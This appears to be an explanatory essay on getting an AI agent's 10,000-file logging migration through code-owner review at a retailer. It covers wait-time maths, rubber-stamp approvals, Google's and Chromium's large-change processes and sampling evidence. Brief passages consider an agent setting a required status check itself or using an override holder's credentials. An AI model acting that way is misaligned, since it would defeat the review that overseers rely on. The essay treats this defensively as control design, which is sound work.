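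While 40 teams have yet to respond, the first response takes 1/40 of a day on average. The next takes another 1/39 of a day, and so on, until the one remaining team takes a full day by itself. The expected wait for *n* teams is the sum of these steps, which mathematicians call a harmonic number:

```
1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n
```

For 40 teams this comes to 4.3 days, and the last four teams account for almost half of it.

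The chance that a single team responds within two days is 1 − e⁻², or about 86.5%. The pull request is ready by then only if all 40 teams respond, and the chance of that is 0.865⁴⁰, or about 0.3%.

| Teams that must approve | Expected wait | Chance that all respond within two days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 days | 86% |
| 4 | 2.1 days | 56% |
| 10 | 2.9 days | 23% |
| 40 | 4.3 days | 0.3% |

The average of 4.3 days for a change to 10,000 files is optimistic, because the model assumes that no team is much slower than the others and that someone is always available to respond.

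Suppose 36 of the teams take half a day on average and the other four take five and a half days. The average across all 40 is still one day, but the expected wait for the last approval rises to about 11.5 days.

Absence has a similar effect. If each team has a 2% chance of having nobody available, there is a 55% chance that at least one of the 40 teams is in that position. If that team's only reviewer has just left for a two-week holiday, the pull request waits two weeks, no matter how quickly the other 39 respond.

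Shared delays can shorten or lengthen the expected wait for all 40 teams to respond. If half of each team's average one-day response time comes from a delay all the teams share, such as a release they are all working on, their responses will tend to arrive together, and the expected wait falls to 2.6 days. But if the release makes every team twice as slow as usual, and they still respond independently, the wait doubles to 8.6 days.

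Meanwhile, other developers keep changing the same files. Each time the agent resolves a conflict, it may alter the diff, and if the retailer dismisses outdated approvals, all 40 teams have to approve again. If this happened every two days, with a 0.3% chance of success each time, the pull request would need about 336 attempts, or nearly two years. In reality, people would approve faster the second time, or an administrator would lose patience and override the rule, neither of which the retailer wanted.

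### Approvals without much reading

Busy owners can also keep up by reading less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

Some of these reviewers may have read the code closely. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. A log line that leaks card numbers, for example, could go unnoticed for months.

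Owners seem especially likely to skim broad changes. Wright reports that Google's local owners often give them "only cursory review" because they trust the engineers behind them. Those engineers specialize in the code they are replacing and have a long record of successful migrations. Owners don't have the same reasons to trust an agent working for someone in another department, but its 15 identical edits to a team's files are just as tedious to review. The retailer could collect 40 approvals without anyone reading the change closely.

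#### When a request goes to a whole team

Owners may also leave a request for a colleague to deal with. People are less likely to act when a task belongs to a group than when it belongs to them personally, which psychologists call the *bystander effect*.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a remedy that Meta tested in a randomized experiment with 12,500 code authors. When an author had asked only a team for a review, the system also assigned one of the three most suitable people, chosen at random. Time in review fell by 11.6%. Reviewers spent about as long on each change as before, so they don't seem to have rushed. The researchers found no significant slowdown in changes that already had a named reviewer, although one developer worried that the assignments would delay other work.

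Cutting every team's response time by 11.6% would shorten the retailer's expected wait from 4.3 days to 3.8, which would help but not solve the problem. The experiment also took place in 2023, when people wrote most of the changes, and a change at Meta needed only one reviewer's acceptance.

The retailer can keep the team as the code owner and have its automation request a review from one member personally. That person should know the code, not just be free. In another of Meta's experiments, the system moved less busy reviewers up its list of suggestions. Authors passed over those who didn't know the code, and reviews took as long as before.

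### One pull request per owner

The retailer could split the agent's change into 40 pull requests, one for each team. Under the same model, about 35 of them would be ready to merge within two days instead of waiting for the slowest team. A conflict in one team's files would no longer cancel the other teams' approvals. The whole migration would still take 4.3 days on average, because the last team to approve would take as long as before.

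According to Wright, Google uses a tool called Rosie to split broad changes by project and ownership. Rosie then tests each part, sends it to a reviewer and submits it separately. If an owner doesn't respond, Rosie adds more reviewers. It also limits how many parts of a change can be open at once. Smaller parts cause fewer conflicts, and the cause of a failed test is much easier to find among 25 files than among 10,000.

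Pan calls splitting the change "strictly worse" than reviewing it once and sampling the results. Splitting gives people more pull requests to coordinate, and some may never merge, which leaves the old and new code side by side, the situation the migration was meant to end.

Google's experience shows that this goes too far. Its engineers merge thousands of such parts a day and have ways to manage a mixture of old and new code. The retailer could keep the old logging function as a short wrapper that calls the new one, so both work until the last team has merged. Meanwhile, an automatic check could reject new uses of the old function. One team should be responsible for finishing the job and deleting the wrapper.

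Pan's objection is stronger when the old and new versions can't work together. If the agent changes the format of a message that 40 services exchange, a service that has merged the change may no longer be able to read messages from one that hasn't. The retailer then has to make every service accept both formats first, or merge everything at once.

Pan is also right that splitting doesn't reduce the reading if all 40 owners still have to judge the same edit. But Google normally avoids this by splitting the change so that the parts can merge separately, and often gives all the reviews to one person.

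### One approver for mechanical edits

At Google, a *global approver* can approve changes anywhere in the repository. Global approvers know the language or library involved and learn from the author what the edits should look like. Wright explains that they use a program to approve the edits that match the expected pattern, and read only the exceptions. Local owners get a review request when the change needs their knowledge of the code, not just their permission.

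Before any of this, the author describes the change and its expected size to a committee of about a dozen experienced engineers, who sometimes reply that a cleanup isn't worth the trouble. Asking whether a cleanup is worthwhile matters more now that an agent can produce the edits for very little money, because reviewers' time still costs as much as before.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, publishes its own version of the process. It introduced the process partly because owners' approvals for dozens of directories had been so slow that developers got one main owner's review and went ahead without the others. Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes* describes the steps:

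1. The author writes a proposal, and an expert on the affected code agrees that the change is a good idea.
2. If a committee member approves the proposal, the author temporarily gets the power to override the owners' approval.
3. A second person spot-checks the edits and approves them all together.
4. The author loses the power once the last edit is in.

An author must use the process for a change they would split into 30 or more parts, unless all the parts have the same owners. The committee can still send a risky or controversial change to the local owners.

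Temporary power to approve changes across all directories saves a great deal of waiting, but it also lets a mistake by two people reach every directory. Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* explains that the second reviewer can be anyone with the right to approve code, so that reviewer may know nothing about sensitive areas such as payments. For an agent's change, the temporary power should go to a person whose credentials the agent can't use.

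The retailer can build something similar on GitHub. It could add a team of global approvers to every ordinary line of the CODEOWNERS file, where one owner's approval is enough, and leave the team off the lines for protected directories. But GitHub would then also ask this team to review every ordinary pull request. Alternatively, an administrator could put one person on the bypass list during the migration. That works only if the owner-approval rule has its own ruleset and someone remembers to remove the exemption afterwards.

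### Reviewing the rewrite once

A reviewer who approves 10,000 edits together needs some evidence that they are all correct. Pan argues that a mechanical change is one decision applied 10,000 times, and that the 63rd reviewer to look at 15 renamed calls knows nothing that the first one didn't. Pan would have someone who understands the logging function review the rewrite rule and its tests, which might take an hour, and then check a random sample of the results.

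The argument depends on how the agent made the edits. If it edited the files one by one, it may have made 10,000 separate decisions, and some may be odd. It is better for the agent to write a small program that makes the replacement. People can review that program, and a separate job can run it on the main branch and compare the result with the pull request. A person then needs to read any file that differs. Because this checks every file, it is stronger evidence than a sample that the agent applied the rule faithfully, but it doesn't show that the rule is right everywhere.

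#### What a clean sample proves

Some changes are too varied for a program, so the retailer has to rely on sampling. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen edits and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of the edits were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%.

If a reviewer checks a random sample of 300 edits from a change with 10,000 and finds no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that the whole change contains no more than about 100. Checking 3,000 edits would bring that limit below ten, but the reviewer would have to read almost a third of the change. Sampling is even less useful for finding a single disastrous edit. If only one edit writes card numbers to the log, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it.

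These figures also assume that the reviewer recognizes every bad edit. If half of them look fine at a glance, a clean sample of 300 only limits the error rate to about 2%.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on where the errors are. A hundred badly worded log messages in the retailer's warehouse software would be a fixable nuisance, but a hundred errors in login and payment code could be a catastrophe. A random sample may miss that code entirely. If 50 of the 10,000 edits are in `/payments/`, there is a 22% chance that the sample includes none of them.

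The payments team also knows what data its code handles, which the first reviewer doesn't. An edit that passes a customer record to the new logging function may look identical in 40 directories, but only the record in `/payments/` contains a card number. Pan's claim about the 63rd reviewer doesn't hold in this case, and Pan's own scheme keeps full team review for logins, billing and database migrations.

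The owners of protected paths should therefore read every edit to their files, even in a change that is otherwise mechanical. The other edits don't have to wait for these reviews. If three of the 40 teams own protected directories, the retailer can put the edits to those directories in separate pull requests and use a global approver for the rest. The expected wait for all three teams is 1.8 days, and the payments team has 50 edits to read.

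### Notices and objection periods

For the other 37 teams, Pan suggests a notice that the change will go ahead unless the team objects within a set number of days. Teams can still raise problems, but a team that never responds can't block the migration.

The weakness is that silence can mean nobody looked. Under the earlier model, about two of the 37 teams wouldn't have looked at the change after three days, and after five days there would still be a 22% chance that at least one hadn't. The bystander effect probably makes this worse, because nobody on the team has to do anything. The risk is acceptable for harmless edits but not for protected paths, where Pan says silence must never count as consent.

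The retailer would have to build the deadline itself, for example with a *required status check*, a test result that GitHub must receive before anyone can merge. A program could report success once five days have passed without an objection. The administrator should make that program the only accepted source of the result, because GitHub warns that otherwise anyone with write access, which could include the agent, can set the check's status.

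Teams should also make clear how they handle an owner's objection. At Google and Chromium, a single owner can't block a broad change just because they dislike it. Google's owners can appeal to the committee, and Chromium expects owners to have a good reason for refusing, since one refusal may keep the whole project from removing the old code. Without a rule like this, setting a deadline for objections could amount to requiring all 37 approvals again.

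A required reviewer rule set to zero approvals is simpler, and suits teams that want to know about a change but have no reason to stop it. However, it has no objection period, so the change may merge before anyone reads the notice. Each rule can cover at most 15 teams, so the retailer would need three rules to notify all 37.

Notices take little effort to send, so a company can easily send too many. If every agent task notifies a dozen teams, people will filter the messages out and miss important ones.

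### Fewer compulsory approvals and smaller changes

The retailer could also require approval from fewer teams. Zakariasson (2026), in *Agentic codeowners*, complains that a safe change to 50 files faces the same review requirements as a three-line change to critical code. GitHub's code-owner setting contributes to this because it applies to every owned file on the branch. The retailer could turn that setting off and use the required reviewer rule to require approval only for its protected directories. If four teams have such directories, the expected wait falls from 4.3 days to 2.1.

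The retailer loses the guarantee that someone who knows the warehouse code has approved a change to it. Requiring one approval from any reviewer wouldn't replace that guarantee.

Chromium's *Code Reviews* recommends many directories with a few specific owners each, instead of large directories with many owners. This helps with ordinary changes because the reviewers know the code. But if one team's directory is divided among three groups of owners, a change across the whole directory needs three approvals instead of one. A company with very specific owners therefore has more need of a global approver.

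A limit on the number of files is easy to enforce. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* advises reviewers to ask for a smaller pull request if the change touches more than five unrelated files. This is sensible when an agent has fixed several things in one change, but it isn't meant for the logging migration, whose files are related. Applying a five-file limit to the migration would produce 2,000 pull requests, and the payments team might get ten of them.

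The number of owners measures the review load better than the number of files. An agent that edits 300 files in one team's directory needs one approval, while an agent that edits 40 files may need 40 if each has a different owner. The retailer could have agents open every pull request as a draft, which would let an automatic check count the teams that must approve it before GitHub notifies them.

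If a change touched files owned by more than, say, ten teams, the pull request would stay a draft until the person who started the agent had read the change, explained why it was worth making, and chosen how to review it. Chromium uses a similar threshold and treats a change as large if it covers more than ten directories with their own owners. For the logging task, the developer would learn that the change affected 40 teams before any of them had to review it.
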